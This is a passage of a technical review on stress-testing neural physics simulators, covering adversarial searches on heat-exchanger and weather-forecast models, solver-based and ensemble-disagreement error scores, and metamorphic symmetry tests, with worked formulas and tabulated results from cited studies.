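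Staying inside the family would also make the search easier. Inlet speed, inlet temperature and peak heat flux fully describe each case, so twenty values of each make 8,000 combinations. S-DeepONet could run them all in about 17 seconds at its reported speed, less time than the shortest evolutionary search took.

The researchers could reply that they were modelling an attacker who corrupts sensor readings, since a hacked sensor can report a profile that no wall produces. That is a fair reason to search a wider set of inputs, but the test then measures resistance to false data, and the correct prediction is the flow in the real exchanger, whose heating hasn't changed. Testing whether the network has learned the physics requires profiles that could exist.

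### Three studies of weather forecasts

Weather models start from an estimate of the current atmosphere on a global grid. Forecasting centres produce this estimate by data assimilation, which combines observations with a recent short-range forecast. The estimate always contains some error, and an attacker can try to hide a change within that error.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, did this with GenCast, a Google model that produces a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. For 100 populated places and random dates in 2022, they searched for changes to the starting data that would cause a forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain two days later. Each search took 50 gradient steps. After each step, they projected the perturbation *δ* of every weather variable separately:

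Π<sub>*ε*</sub>(*δ*) = (*δ* − *μ*) · min(*ε*, *σ*)/*σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *δ* over the globe. The perturbation therefore averages zero and has a spread of at most *ε*.

The attack perturbs the whole grid. They describe it as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, about as much as tampering with one satellite, but that percentage refers to the increase in overall noise, which they capped at 0.25%. If the natural error has standard deviation *σ<sub>b</sub>* and the perturbation adds to it like independent noise, the total is √(*σ<sub>b</sub>*² + *ε*²), so a 0.25% increase allows *ε* to reach about 7% of *σ<sub>b</sub>*.

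On average, an increase of about 0.08% was enough to make the wind or temperature forecast extreme, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. At the cap, the search raised the forecast wind by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. It could also hide real events, and in one test it moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

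A statistical test given the exact variance of the natural error detected only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. But the test checked only whether the total variance had increased. Like the heat exchanger study's distance calculation, it did not account for how the changes were arranged across places and variables. *PhysXAI* (2026) trains a detector for unphysical forecasts, partly on examples whose winds have been rotated so that they no longer match the pressure field. A variance test could miss this error because rotation leaves every wind speed unchanged. The test therefore cannot establish whether Imgrund's perturbations have a fault of this kind.

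After their unlimited search, Arif and colleagues ran one that changed only the temperature two metres above the ground, and in one version they changed it only over South America. A smoothness penalty removed visible patches. They also penalized values outside limits meant to be realistic, but the limits they list are almost zero for 19 of the 20 variables, so the penalty can hardly have separated realistic values from unrealistic ones.

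They report that the global temperature perturbation was 0.565 times as large as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise covered all 20 variables but the perturbation was concentrated in one, so the perturbation's typical size per changed value was 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations. For South America the reported ratio was 0.105, but the same calculation gives 0.59 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is the global spread of near-surface temperature, roughly 20 °C, these are changes of about 15 °C and 12 °C.

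The search left wind, pressure and the temperature of the air above unchanged, which *Forecasting Fails* presents as making the attack harder to notice. This is a defect in a test of physics, because a continent's surface air cannot warm by that much while everything around it stays the same. *Forecasting Fails* also shows results for a single starting date and gives no success rate, so it demonstrates that the method can steer FourCastNet, but not how often.

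Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, use GenCast itself to keep the changed state plausible. Their aim was to find changes to the atmosphere that might prevent extreme rain. While GenCast removes noise to produce the next state, they adjust each partly cleaned version *Ẑ* in the direction that reduces later rain in a target region:

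*Z̃* = *Ẑ* − *λ*∇*L*,

where *L* is the average forecast rain there and *λ* sets the strength. The remaining noise-removal steps pull the state back towards weather like that in GenCast's training data. They make no adjustment at the last noise level.

They tested the guided method on all 219 events in 2022 that passed their threshold for extreme rain, and compared it with Imgrund's. Both methods changed only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the target time. Imgrund's method removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target region and brought every extreme point below the threshold. With *λ* = 7,500, the guided method also brought every point below the threshold, while removing 80% of the rain and changing the forecast elsewhere about a fifth as much as Imgrund's did, measured by root-mean-square difference. In the examples shown, the guided method moved rain into neighbouring areas. Imgrund's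 made the rain nearly vanish, in two cases with no effect nearby, which is suspicious because the water has to go somewhere.

Ueyama and colleagues add three plausibility checks. The guided changes were largest in the lower and middle atmosphere, where heavy rain forms, while Imgrund's were largest higher up. The guided states also stayed closer to real weather in GenCast's internal representation, and in the examples shown they carried over better to GraphCast. The internal-representation check is weak evidence because it uses the same model that is being tested. The GraphCast check is more independent, but GraphCast learned from the same kind of historical data and may share some of GenCast's errors.

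### Whether the real system would have diverged too

As with the heat exchanger, a changed prediction may still be correct. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a real one might also have produced a storm from the altered start. None of the three studies ran a physics-based weather model to check. Ueyama and colleagues explain that such models need balanced starting conditions and that an unbalanced perturbation may quickly die out in them. That outcome would still be useful to a tester, because if a disturbance fades in the physics-based model but grows into a hurricane in the network, the network's prediction from that start is wrong.

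Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran groups of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in neural models they did not grow this rapidly. Larger differences grew at similar rates in both. So for ordinary disturbances, neural weather models are not sensitive enough to tiny ones and are not too sensitive in general. A search, however, follows the directions to which a network is most sensitive, and in the turbulence experiments those were almost perpendicular to the directions to which the true flow is most sensitive.

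In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested those directions in a smaller system, a fluid layer heated from below. They trained four networks and calculated the gradient of the temperature in a target region 20 steps later with respect to the starting state. They compared these gradients with those from the solver's adjoint, a program that calculates them for the true equations. All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps.

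| Network, from most to least accurate forecast | Relative error of its gradient | Cosine similarity to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | about 2 | about 0.3 |

A relative error above 1 is worse than guessing that the starting state has no effect. The table can also be used to estimate how misleading a gradient search would be. Let *r* be the length of the network's gradient divided by that of the true one, *e* the relative error and *c* the cosine similarity. Then *e*² = *r*² − 2*rc* + 1, which gives *r* ≈ 2.1 for Swin Transformer. For a small step along the network's gradient, the network predicts a change *r*/*c* times the true one, which is about seven times for Swin Transformer. For IFactFormer-RB, *r*/*c* is close to 1. These figures combine averages over many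 test cases, so they indicate only the scale.

By this estimate, gradient quality depends heavily on the network, and forecast accuracy is not a reliable guide to it. Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its gradient was no better than the worst forecaster's. Checking a gradient against the network's own response to a small change does not help either, because it shows only that the gradient describes the network correctly. All four networks passed that check.

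### When the set is too tight

Strict limits carry the opposite risk. A set drawn closely around the training data leaves out rare conditions, which are often the ones where a simulator fails. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes, or "gray swans", among the known failures of neural weather models, which typically learn from about 40 years of data. An extreme with a 1% chance of occurring each year at a given place has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing in such a record. A generative model trained on the same record will tend to assign low probability to states missing from it. If that model is also the one under test, the search may avoid the states it never learned to predict.

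The heat exchanger study's ranges are too loose for the heating profile and too tight for the inlet. The data cover speeds from 4 to 5 metres per second and temperatures from 263 to 323 kelvin, but the search may insert only speeds between 4.25 and 4.77 and temperatures between 275 and 309. If it changes both, it can reach only about 30% of the combinations in the data. The researchers chose narrow ranges to keep the attack hidden, and they expect wider ones to raise its success rate. A tester has no reason to hide, so limits chosen to avoid detection are the wrong ones to copy.

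Testers can widen a family of inputs while keeping its structure. A real heater won't produce a perfect half sine, so a tester could write the profile as *a*<sub>1</sub> sin(π*z*/*H*) + *a*<sub>2</sub> sin(2π*z*/*H*) + *a*<sub>3</sub> sin(3π*z*/*H*) and let *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub> vary within the range measured on real equipment. The profiles would stay smooth, and the search would still cover only five numbers.

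It also helps to run the search in several nested sets. If *X*<sub>1</sub> lies inside *X*<sub>2</sub>, any counterexample in *X*<sub>1</sub> is also in *X*<sub>2</sub>, so the worst violation in *X*<sub>2</sub> is at least as large as the worst in *X*<sub>1</sub>. Finding no violation in *X*<sub>1</sub> does not rule out violations elsewhere in *X*<sub>2</sub>. If a failure appears only in the widest set, the tester has to reconsider whether such an input could occur.

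Constraints from physics, such as zero divergence or positive density, can apply to every set of inputs, because they exclude only impossible ones. The search can relax only the limits taken from training data, step by step. Relaxing them matters most when a planner or optimizer will use the simulator.

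## Comparing the model with a solver or with other models

In differential testing, software engineers give the same input to two programs that do the same job and look for inputs on which the outputs differ. This method suits neural simulators because a second predictor often exists, either the numerical solver that produced the training data or another network trained for the same task. The score *S*(*x*) is then the difference between the two predictions. The difference from the solver is close to the true error, but each score requires a solver run. Comparing the model with other networks takes much less computation but can miss mistakes that the networks share.

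### Three scores for a changed input

Sun compared three scores in a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in October 2026. Let *F* be the network, *G* the solver, *x* the original input and *x*′ the input after the search has changed it.

- The change score, ‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖, measures how far the network's prediction moved.
- The old-answer score, ‖*F*(*x*′) − *G*(*x*)‖, compares the new prediction with the solver's answer for the original input.
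- The solver score, ‖*F*(*x*′) − *G*(*x*′)‖, compares it with the solver's answer for the changed input.

A perfect network has *F* = *G* everywhere, so its solver score is always zero. Its change score and old-answer score both equal ‖*G*(*x*′) − *G*(*x*)‖, the distance the correct answer moved. If the correct output is always twice the input, and the search raises the input from 1 to 1.1, a perfect network's output moves from 2 to 2.2 and scores 0.2 on both. A network that always outputs 2 scores zero on both, although its output is now wrong by 0.2.

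The old-answer score comes from image classification, where a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The heat exchanger study's score *E* was the change score divided by the size of the original prediction.

### Following the gradient through the solver

Gradient ascent on the solver score needs the derivatives of both predictors. If *e* = *F*(*x*′) − *G*(*x*′), the gradient of half the squared score is

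*J<sub>F</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*e* − *J<sub>G</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*e*,

where the matrices *J<sub>F</sub>* and *J<sub>G</sub>* describe how the two outputs respond to a small change in each input value. Backpropagation through the network gives the first term, and the solver's adjoint gives the second. The adjoint works backwards from output to input, and a single run gives the derivative with respect to every input value at once. Without one, a tester would have to nudge the input values one at a time. Sun's fluid-flow problem has 256 × 256 = 65,536 of them, and two solver runs for each would make 131,072 runs per search step.

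Sun wrote the solvers in software that derives the adjoint automatically. For other solvers that already have an adjoint, Sun describes holding the network's prediction fixed as a target and using the adjoint to compute the gradient of the squared distance between the solver's output and that target. This works only if the adjoint covers the inputs that the search changes. An adjoint built for optimizing the shape of a wing, for example, may not give derivatives with respect to the starting flow.

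Memory is the largest obstacle. An ordinary solver run can discard each state once it has computed the next, but the adjoint starts at the last state and needs the earlier ones as it works backward. Sun's flow solver takes 4,000 time steps, and storing one number per grid point at every step takes about a gigabyte. With the temporary values inside each step, the search on a single input took up to about 21 gigabytes. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some states and recomputing the others during the backward run. Storing one state in 20 cut the memory to about 5 gigabytes and made each search step 16% slower. On a three-dimensional grid of 256 points a side, the states alone would take about 250 gigabytes. Sun did not test problems of that size.

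The adjoint also slows the search. For 50 inputs to Burgers' equation, one search step took 0.008 seconds with the change score, 0.17 seconds with a solver run added, and 0.63 seconds with both the solver run and the adjoint added.

### How much error each score finds

Sun trained Fourier neural operators on three standard problems. The input is the starting velocity for Burgers' equation, a permeability map for Darcy flow (steady seepage of fluid through porous material), and the starting vorticity, or local rotation, for the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The permeability map contains only the values 3 and 12, so the Darcy search only switches cells between those two values.

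Each search maximized one score. Sun then measured the gap between the network and the solver at the input the search had found. The table shows the smallest and largest permitted change for each problem. Units differ between problems, so only figures for the same problem are comparable.

| Problem and permitted change | Change score | Old-answer score | Solver score | Cases in which the solver score found the largest gap |
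|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 50 of 50 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 | 50 of 50 |
| Darcy, 100 cells | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 14 of 20 |
| Darcy, 875 cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 | 20 of 20 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 | 18 of 20 |

The Burgers figures are sums of squared errors, and on that scale the published error on the unchanged inputs is 0.105. The change score and the old-answer score therefore led the search to inputs that the network predicted slightly better than the originals. With the solver score, the squared error rose about sevenfold, a 2.6-fold rise in the error itself. Sun's analysis suggests that searching for the largest change in output leads to the places where the network has learned the physics best, because the changes that move the output most tend to affect the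 network and the solver alike. The two differ on finer, more oscillating changes.

Running the solver without using its derivative did not help on Burgers' equation. Sun tried recomputing *G*(*x*′) at every step while leaving out the *J<sub>G</sub>* term, and the search ended at 0.087. Without that term, the search picks each step to widen the gap as if the solver's answer stayed fixed, but the answer changes with the input. Sun also imitated Adesoji and Chen's lookup of the nearest solved case. With 20,000 cases, it reached 0.185, a quarter of what the search with the full gradient reached.

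A tester whose solver has no adjoint can still use the solver score with differential evolution, but each of the thousands of candidates needs its own solver run. If the feasible set has only two or three parameters, such as the bumps that Roy and colleagues added to Burgers' equation, a grid of a few hundred solver runs would also work.

Even the full gradient does not find the true worst case. On Navier–Stokes at the largest permitted change, a variant that ignored some of the solver's derivatives found a slightly larger average gap (330 against 325), and the full gradient beat every alternative in only 3 of 20 cases. The rule for updating the input mattered more. In a test on three flow inputs, adding a small step to the previous change at each iteration reached a gap of 255, while discarding the previous change and jumping straight to the edge of the permitted range reached 85. On Burgers'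 equation, the jumping rule did slightly better. The largest gap a search finds is therefore a lower limit on the worst case, and a poorly chosen rule can find a gap only a third as large as another rule would.

### Gains and limits of retraining

Sun then retrained the networks on the inputs the searches found, running a new search against the current network for every batch. The table shows the average errors for Burgers' equation after 7.4 hours of training with each method. The unfamiliar inputs come from 50 collections with rougher or larger velocities, square waves and other shapes missing from the original data.

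| Training inputs | Error on ordinary inputs | Error on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Found with the change score | 0.28% | 4.3% |
| Found with the old-answer score | 0.31% | 4.4% |
| Found with the solver score, no adjoint | 0.24% | 4.0% |
| Found with the solver score and adjoint | 0.46% | 2.3% |
| Random changes with new solver answers | 0.16% | 3.7% |

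Random changes did best on ordinary inputs because they need no search, so the network completed almost eight times as many passes through the data. They also gave the best protection on those inputs when Sun attacked the retrained networks again, with a worst squared error half as large as after training with the full solver score. On unfamiliar inputs, the network trained with the full solver score had a worst error about a third as large as the randomly trained network's. The search may therefore help little when a developer knows which inputs users will supply, but it helps more when unfamiliar inputs are likely.

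The answers paired with the changed inputs matter more than how a developer chooses those inputs. Sun trained another network on randomly changed inputs but kept the solver's answers for the unchanged ones. After 1,000 passes, its error on unfamiliar inputs was 16%, almost three times that of the original network. Training with new solver answers for the same number of passes gave an error of 4.4%.

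The trade-off was sharper for Darcy flow, where training with the solver score cut the average error on unfamiliar maps from about 9% to about 5% but raised it on ordinary ones from 2.3% to 4.0%. For Navier–Stokes, Sun had enough computing time for only six rounds, since a full run of 500 passes would have taken an estimated 446 days on one graphics processor. The six rounds lowered the error on 366 of 482 test collections but raised it on 78 of 80 collections whose starting values all lay between −1.5 and −1.0. Sun did not repeat the training with different random starting weights, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

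### When the solver causes the gap

The solver's answer is also an approximation. Let *u* be the exact solution for the changed input and let *η* = ‖*G*(*x*′) − *u*‖ be the solver's error. If the solver score is *S*, the network's true error lies between *S* − *η* and *S* + *η*. A score smaller than *η* is no evidence against the network. A search makes this problem worse than in ordinary testing, because solver failures raise the score just as much as network failures.

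For example, Sun's Darcy solver calculates the flow between two neighbouring cells using the arithmetic mean of their permeabilities, which is 7.5 for cells of 3 and 12. If each cell has uniform permeability and the fluid flows straight from one to the other, the correct value is the harmonic mean, 2/(1/3 + 1/12) = 4.8, because the less permeable cell limits the flow. The error matters little for a map made of large patches, where few cells lie on a boundary. But a search that flips individual cells can create many new boundaries, so part of the gap it finds between the model and the solver may come from the solver's error. Dividing every cell of the found map into smaller ones and solving again would show how much.

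A network can also be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained networks only on data from coarse solvers, then compared both the networks and the coarse solvers with a more accurate solver. In some settings, the networks stayed closer to the accurate solver over long rollouts than the training solver did. They had learned a smoother version of the dynamics, or one whose errors built up more slowly. Koehler and Thuerey stress that this depends on the equation, the network, the measure of error and the length of the rollout. When a network is more accurate than its training solver, a tester who uses that solver as the reference will attribute the solver's error to the network.

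Rerunning the solver on a finer grid with shorter time steps takes little compute compared with the search, since a tester needs to check only the inputs that the search returned. If the solver's answer hardly changes, *η* is probably small and the gap comes from the network. This check will not catch an error in the equations themselves, which stays the same at every resolution.

### Disagreement among several networks

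When solver runs are too expensive for every search step, a tester can train several networks and look for inputs on which they disagree. The networks may differ in their random starting weights, in the part of the data each one trains on, or in their design. Chemists call such a group a committee, and machine learning researchers call it an ensemble. For *M* networks with mean prediction *F̄*, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance:

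*σ*²(*x*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) − *F̄*(*x*)‖² / (*M* − 1).

A numerical solver gives essentially the same answer each time it runs on the same input, so disagreement cannot come from noise in the physics. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) attributes most of the uncertainty to limited data and imperfect training.

Because only one answer is correct, networks that disagree cannot all be right. If *y* is the correct answer, the average squared error of the members splits exactly into two parts:

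(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F<sub>m</sub>* − *y*‖² = ((*M* − 1)/*M*) *σ*² + ‖*F̄* − *y*‖².

The second part is never negative, so the members' average squared error is at least (*M* − 1)/*M* times the disagreement. If two networks differ by *d*, at least one is wrong by *d*/2 or more. A large disagreement therefore proves, without a solver run, that at least one network is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one, and the mean prediction may still be correct. A small disagreement does not show that the networks are accurate, because the second part, the error that the members share, can have any size.

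### Searching for molecules that the networks disagree about

Chemists have used this method most, because their reference calculations are slow compared with their neural networks. A neural interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The reference is usually density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method.

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, searched for arrangements on which five such networks disagreed about the forces. Disagreement alone would lead the search to atoms jammed on top of one another, where the networks have no data and no real molecule goes. They therefore multiplied it by the Boltzmann probability, which falls as the energy of an arrangement rises:

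*S*(*X*) = *p*(*X*) *σ<sub>F</sub>*²(*X*), with *p*(*X*) = exp(−*Ē*(*X*)/*kT*)/*Q*.

Here *Ē* is the networks' mean predicted energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature, *σ<sub>F</sub>*² is the variance of the predicted forces, and *Q* is a constant that does not affect the search. The search starts from a known arrangement, shifts the atoms slightly at random, and then moves them by gradient ascent. The researchers run the reference calculation only on the final arrangements, add the results to the training data, and retrain all the networks.

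The temperature sets how strongly the weight penalizes high-energy arrangements. For ammonia, the researchers set *kT* to 20 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 0.6 at room temperature. An extra 20 kilocalories per mole therefore lowers an arrangement's score by a factor of only 2.7, whereas at room temperature the factor would be more than 10<sup>14</sup>. They chose the high value so that disagreement, not temperature, would limit the search. The weight only loosely discourages extreme energies, and *p*(*X*) is not the probability of finding the arrangement in a real experiment.

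The weight also depends on the networks under test. If all five wrongly predict a low energy for an impossible arrangement, the weight will not keep the search away from it. If they wrongly predict a very high energy for a possible one, the search will avoid an arrangement it should examine.

The researchers first tested the method on an artificial energy surface with two valleys, using training data from only the deeper one. The first networks predicted a single valley, but their predictions differed in the region of the second. After several rounds of searching and retraining, the networks reproduced both valleys. Over more than 100 repetitions, changing the training points randomly instead of searching gave a median error two to three times as high, even though it used more reference calculations.

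In ammonia, the nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of the three hydrogens, like an umbrella turning inside out. Networks trained on 78 arrangements underestimated the energy needed for this by about 1 kilocalorie per mole. One round of training with 30 arrangements found by the search brought the error below 0.25. The first networks always produced impossible motion in simulations, such as atoms flying apart. After two rounds, 83% of the simulations stayed stable, compared with 63% for networks trained on random arrangements. Disagreement among the networks about forces was a better guide to error than disagreement about energy.

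For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used for testing, moving atoms individually did not capture the rotation of its bonds, so the researchers searched over two rotation angles instead. The retrained networks gave longer stable simulations, except near one combination of angles where they had discarded very high-energy arrangements from the training data.

Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, subtracted the model's uncertainty from its predicted energy, so that the simulated molecule drifted towards arrangements that the model was unsure about. At 300 kelvin, the biased simulation explored alanine dipeptide almost as widely as an ordinary simulation at 1,200 kelvin, and the final force error was less than half that of an ordinary simulation at 300 kelvin. They also replaced the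 ensemble with an uncertainty measure from a single network, based on how sensitive its output is to its weights. This measure tracked the error about as well as an ensemble of three did, with less computation.

The solver score may also work for molecules. The force on an atom is minus the derivative of the energy with respect to its position, and reference calculations supply forces along with energies. One calculation would therefore give both the correct energy and its gradient, without a separate adjoint calculation. Sun suggests this approach but has not tried it. The search would need a reference calculation at every step, while the ensemble method needs one only at the end.

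### Turning disagreement into an error estimate

Disagreement usually understates the error, as the missing second part of the formula would lead one to expect. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, corrected for this with a formula fitted to cases with known answers:

*σ*<sub>cal</sub> = *a* · *σ<sup>b</sup>*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the predictions. They chose *a* and *b* so that the actual errors, divided by *σ*<sub>cal</sub>, followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 as closely as possible. Their search then did not look for the largest disagreement. It moved the atoms until the calibrated estimate reached a chosen level *δ*, by minimizing (*σ*<sub>cal</sub> − *δ*)².

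The method was tested on liquid water with 20 networks, starting from 40 atomic arrangements. With calibration, the actual force errors were close to the target. Without it, they were about twice as large. The method worked for targets up to about 200 millielectronvolts per ångström (a unit of force at atomic scale). Above that, the actual errors exceeded the target because the calibration data contained few cases with errors that large. Reliable calibration needed about ten networks, but the search afterwards needed only a few.

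The limit at 200 matters for anyone looking for the worst failure, because a calibration applies to inputs like those used to fit it, and a search for the largest error is designed to move away from those inputs. Cezar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for moderate errors, which suited their purpose of collecting training data. Starting from a single arrangement of 64 water molecules, they reached stable simulations with about 80 training arrangements for one network design and 220 to 350 for another.

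The calibration test was also easier than a real application, because the reference that supplied the "correct" forces was a neural network of the same design as the 20 under test. The tested networks could therefore come close to representing the reference exactly, and errors caused by the network design had little chance of appearing. The calibration may hold less well against a quantum-mechanical reference.

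### Errors that all the networks share

Cezar and colleagues point out that the members of a committee may all give the same wrong answer. Networks trained on the same data lack the same examples, and if the data come from a coarse solver, they all learn the solver's errors. Networks of the same design also share its limits. For example, if none can represent a shock wave, they may all smooth it out in the same way.

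*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes three studies in which disagreement between networks was an unreliable guide to error. Perez and colleagues found that, for a large general-purpose potential applied to defects in tungsten, disagreement reflected the variation between networks but missed the errors built into the model. Another group found that disagreement can level off or even fall as the error grows on unfamiliar inputs. In that case, a search that maximizes disagreement would stop short of the worst errors. A third study found that ensembles of a widely used type of network were overconfident and predicted their errors poorly.

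The evidence for neural operators is similar. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* measured the correlation between ensemble disagreement and error directly.

In that 2026 study, disagreement within an ensemble of differently designed networks had a correlation of 0.08 with actual error, and disagreement within an ensemble of similar networks had a correlation of 0.10. If disagreement and error were roughly normally distributed, then at a correlation of 0.08 the tenth of inputs with the most disagreement would contain about one in eight of the tenth with the largest errors, compared with one in ten for a random choice. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) reports that ensembles estimate the overall error consistently, but that their estimates for a single input can vary substantially with the training set.

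*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports how three kinds of uncertainty estimate correlate with error on seven collections of unfamiliar molecules and materials. For one potential, trained on two different data sets, the 42 correlations run from −0.32 to 0.41, and 20 are negative. When the correlation is negative, the estimate tends to be lower where the error is higher, so searching where the estimate is highest would be worse than choosing at random.

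In contrast, *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines potentials of different designs and finds a strong linear relation between disagreement and error across classes of material. This may be because different designs are less likely to share a mistake, although they brought no benefit in the neural operator study. The range of test cases may also matter. Errors differ greatly between classes of material, so even a crude estimate can rank the errors, whereas the cases in a single benchmark are often about equally hard.

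A search for disagreement can still be useful when disagreement correlates only weakly with error. The correlation measures how well disagreement ranks ordinary inputs, where the error that the networks share may dominate. The search looks for extreme disagreement, and by the formula for the members' average error, at least one network must be wrong wherever they disagree. The search misses failures on which the networks agree.

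Statistical calibration cannot fill this gap. Conformal prediction, which Zaverkin and colleagues used, rescales an uncertainty estimate so that it understates the error in at most a chosen share of cases, such as 5%. This works even when the estimate correlates poorly with the error, but it requires new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration cases, and inputs chosen by a search come from a different one.

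A tester can estimate how often the networks share a large error by running the solver on inputs where they agree. If 100 randomly chosen inputs with low disagreement all have small errors, large errors probably affect fewer than 3% of such inputs, since at a rate of 3% the chance of finding none in 100 would be just under 5% (0.97<sup>100</sup>). The test doesn't show how large the worst error could be.

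## Testing with symmetries: metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing uses only the simulator under test, without a solver or other networks for comparison. The tester runs the simulator on one input, changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer, runs it again and compares the two outputs. For example, if mirroring the starting flow in a symmetric channel does not mirror the prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

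### Origins in software testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs in *Metamorphic Testing*. One example is a program that finds the shortest path through a network, such as a road map. On a large map, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*, so the tester can swap the ends, run the program again and compare the two distances. The relation may not hold if some streets are one-way. Another example is a program that solves linear equations, where swapping two of the equations must not change the solution.

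For a simulator *f*, an input *x* and a transformation *T*, the general relation is

*f*(*Tx*) = *T*′*f*(*x*),

where *T*′ is the matching change to the output. To measure a violation, the tester maps the second output back to the original coordinates with a rule *ρ*, such as mirroring it again, and calculates

*v*(*x*, *T*) = ‖*ρf*(*Tx*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖.

In standard terminology, a model is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input, as a velocity field should under rotation, and invariant if its output stays the same, as total energy should (Agdestein and Sanderse, 2026, *Approaching the optimal closure*).

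### Four relations for one flow

A two-dimensional incompressible fluid fills a periodic box, where fluid that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side, and no outside force acts on it. At the start, the horizontal velocity at height *y* is *U* sin(*ky*) and the vertical velocity is zero, so layers of fluid slide past one another and the viscosity *ν* slows them. After one prediction step of length *τ*, the exact horizontal velocity is *qU* sin(*ky*), with *q* = exp(−*νk*²*τ*). The table shows what a correct simulator must predict for each of four changes to this input.

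| Change | New starting velocity (horizontal, vertical) | Required prediction after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the flow up by *c* | *U* sin(*k*(*y* − *c*)), 0 | *qU* sin(*k*(*y* − *c*)), 0 |
| Mirror top and bottom | −*U* sin(*ky*), 0 | −*qU* sin(*ky*), 0 |
| Add an upward velocity *V* everywhere | *U* sin(*ky*), *V* | *qU* sin(*k*(*y* − *Vτ*)), *V* |
| Halve all sizes and double all speeds | 2*U* sin(2*ky*), 0 | 2*q*⁴*U* sin(2*ky*), 0 |

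The same relations hold for any other flow in this box, including flows with no known solution, which are the ones a tester cares about.

Shifting the flow is not a valid test when the box has walls, because the shift changes the flow's position relative to them. A force that acts at a fixed place, such as the push from a fan, also has to shift with the flow.

Mirroring a flow must flip the sign of the velocity component perpendicular to the mirror line. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) gives this rule for both components and confirms it on the solver. The relation does not hold if an obstacle is off-centre, or if the mirror swaps up and down in a heated fluid under gravity.

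Adding a constant velocity *V* everywhere is the same as watching the flow from a moving frame, so over a time *τ* the pattern must also drift by *Vτ*. The formula for uniform motion in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) adds the velocity but omits the drift. If the pattern drifts by a tenth of a wavelength, a tester who applied this formula as written would measure a violation of about 62% in the horizontal velocity of a perfect simulator. Fixed walls or obstacles invalidate the relation, because they would have to move too. For unforced flow, Agdestein and Sanderse's list of symmetries also includes accelerating frames, with a matching correction to the pressure. The forcing in their turbulence simulations rules these out, leaving only frames that move at constant velocity.

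In the last row, the smaller and faster flow evolves four times as quickly, so one prediction for it must match four successive predictions for the original. For a general factor *λ*, the rule is *w*(*x*, *t*) → *λw*(*λx*, *λ*²*t*), and any force must be multiplied by *λ*³. In a periodic box, the rescaled pattern fits only if *λ* is a whole number. Other combinations of size and speed also require changing the viscosity, which is possible only if the simulator takes viscosity as an input.

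The simulation grid further limits which symmetries a test can use. Agdestein and Sanderse show that a uniform three-dimensional grid keeps only 48 of the infinitely many rotations and reflections, those that map a cube onto itself. Shifts must be by whole cells, and any other transformation needs interpolation, which adds its own error.

### Separating a faulty model from a misapplied relation

A test can therefore fail because the tester used a relation where it doesn't hold. Li and colleagues admit a relation only if it meets four conditions:

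1. It has a basis in the physics or in the way the software represents the problem.
2. The input meets the conditions that the transformation needs.
3. The boundaries keep their meaning after the transformation, and the tester can map the new output back for comparison.
4. The tolerance is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

Many plausible relations fail these conditions. Three language models proposed 25 relations without seeing the conditions, and a panel of rater models kept four, downgraded two to approximate stress tests, rejected 13 and deferred six.

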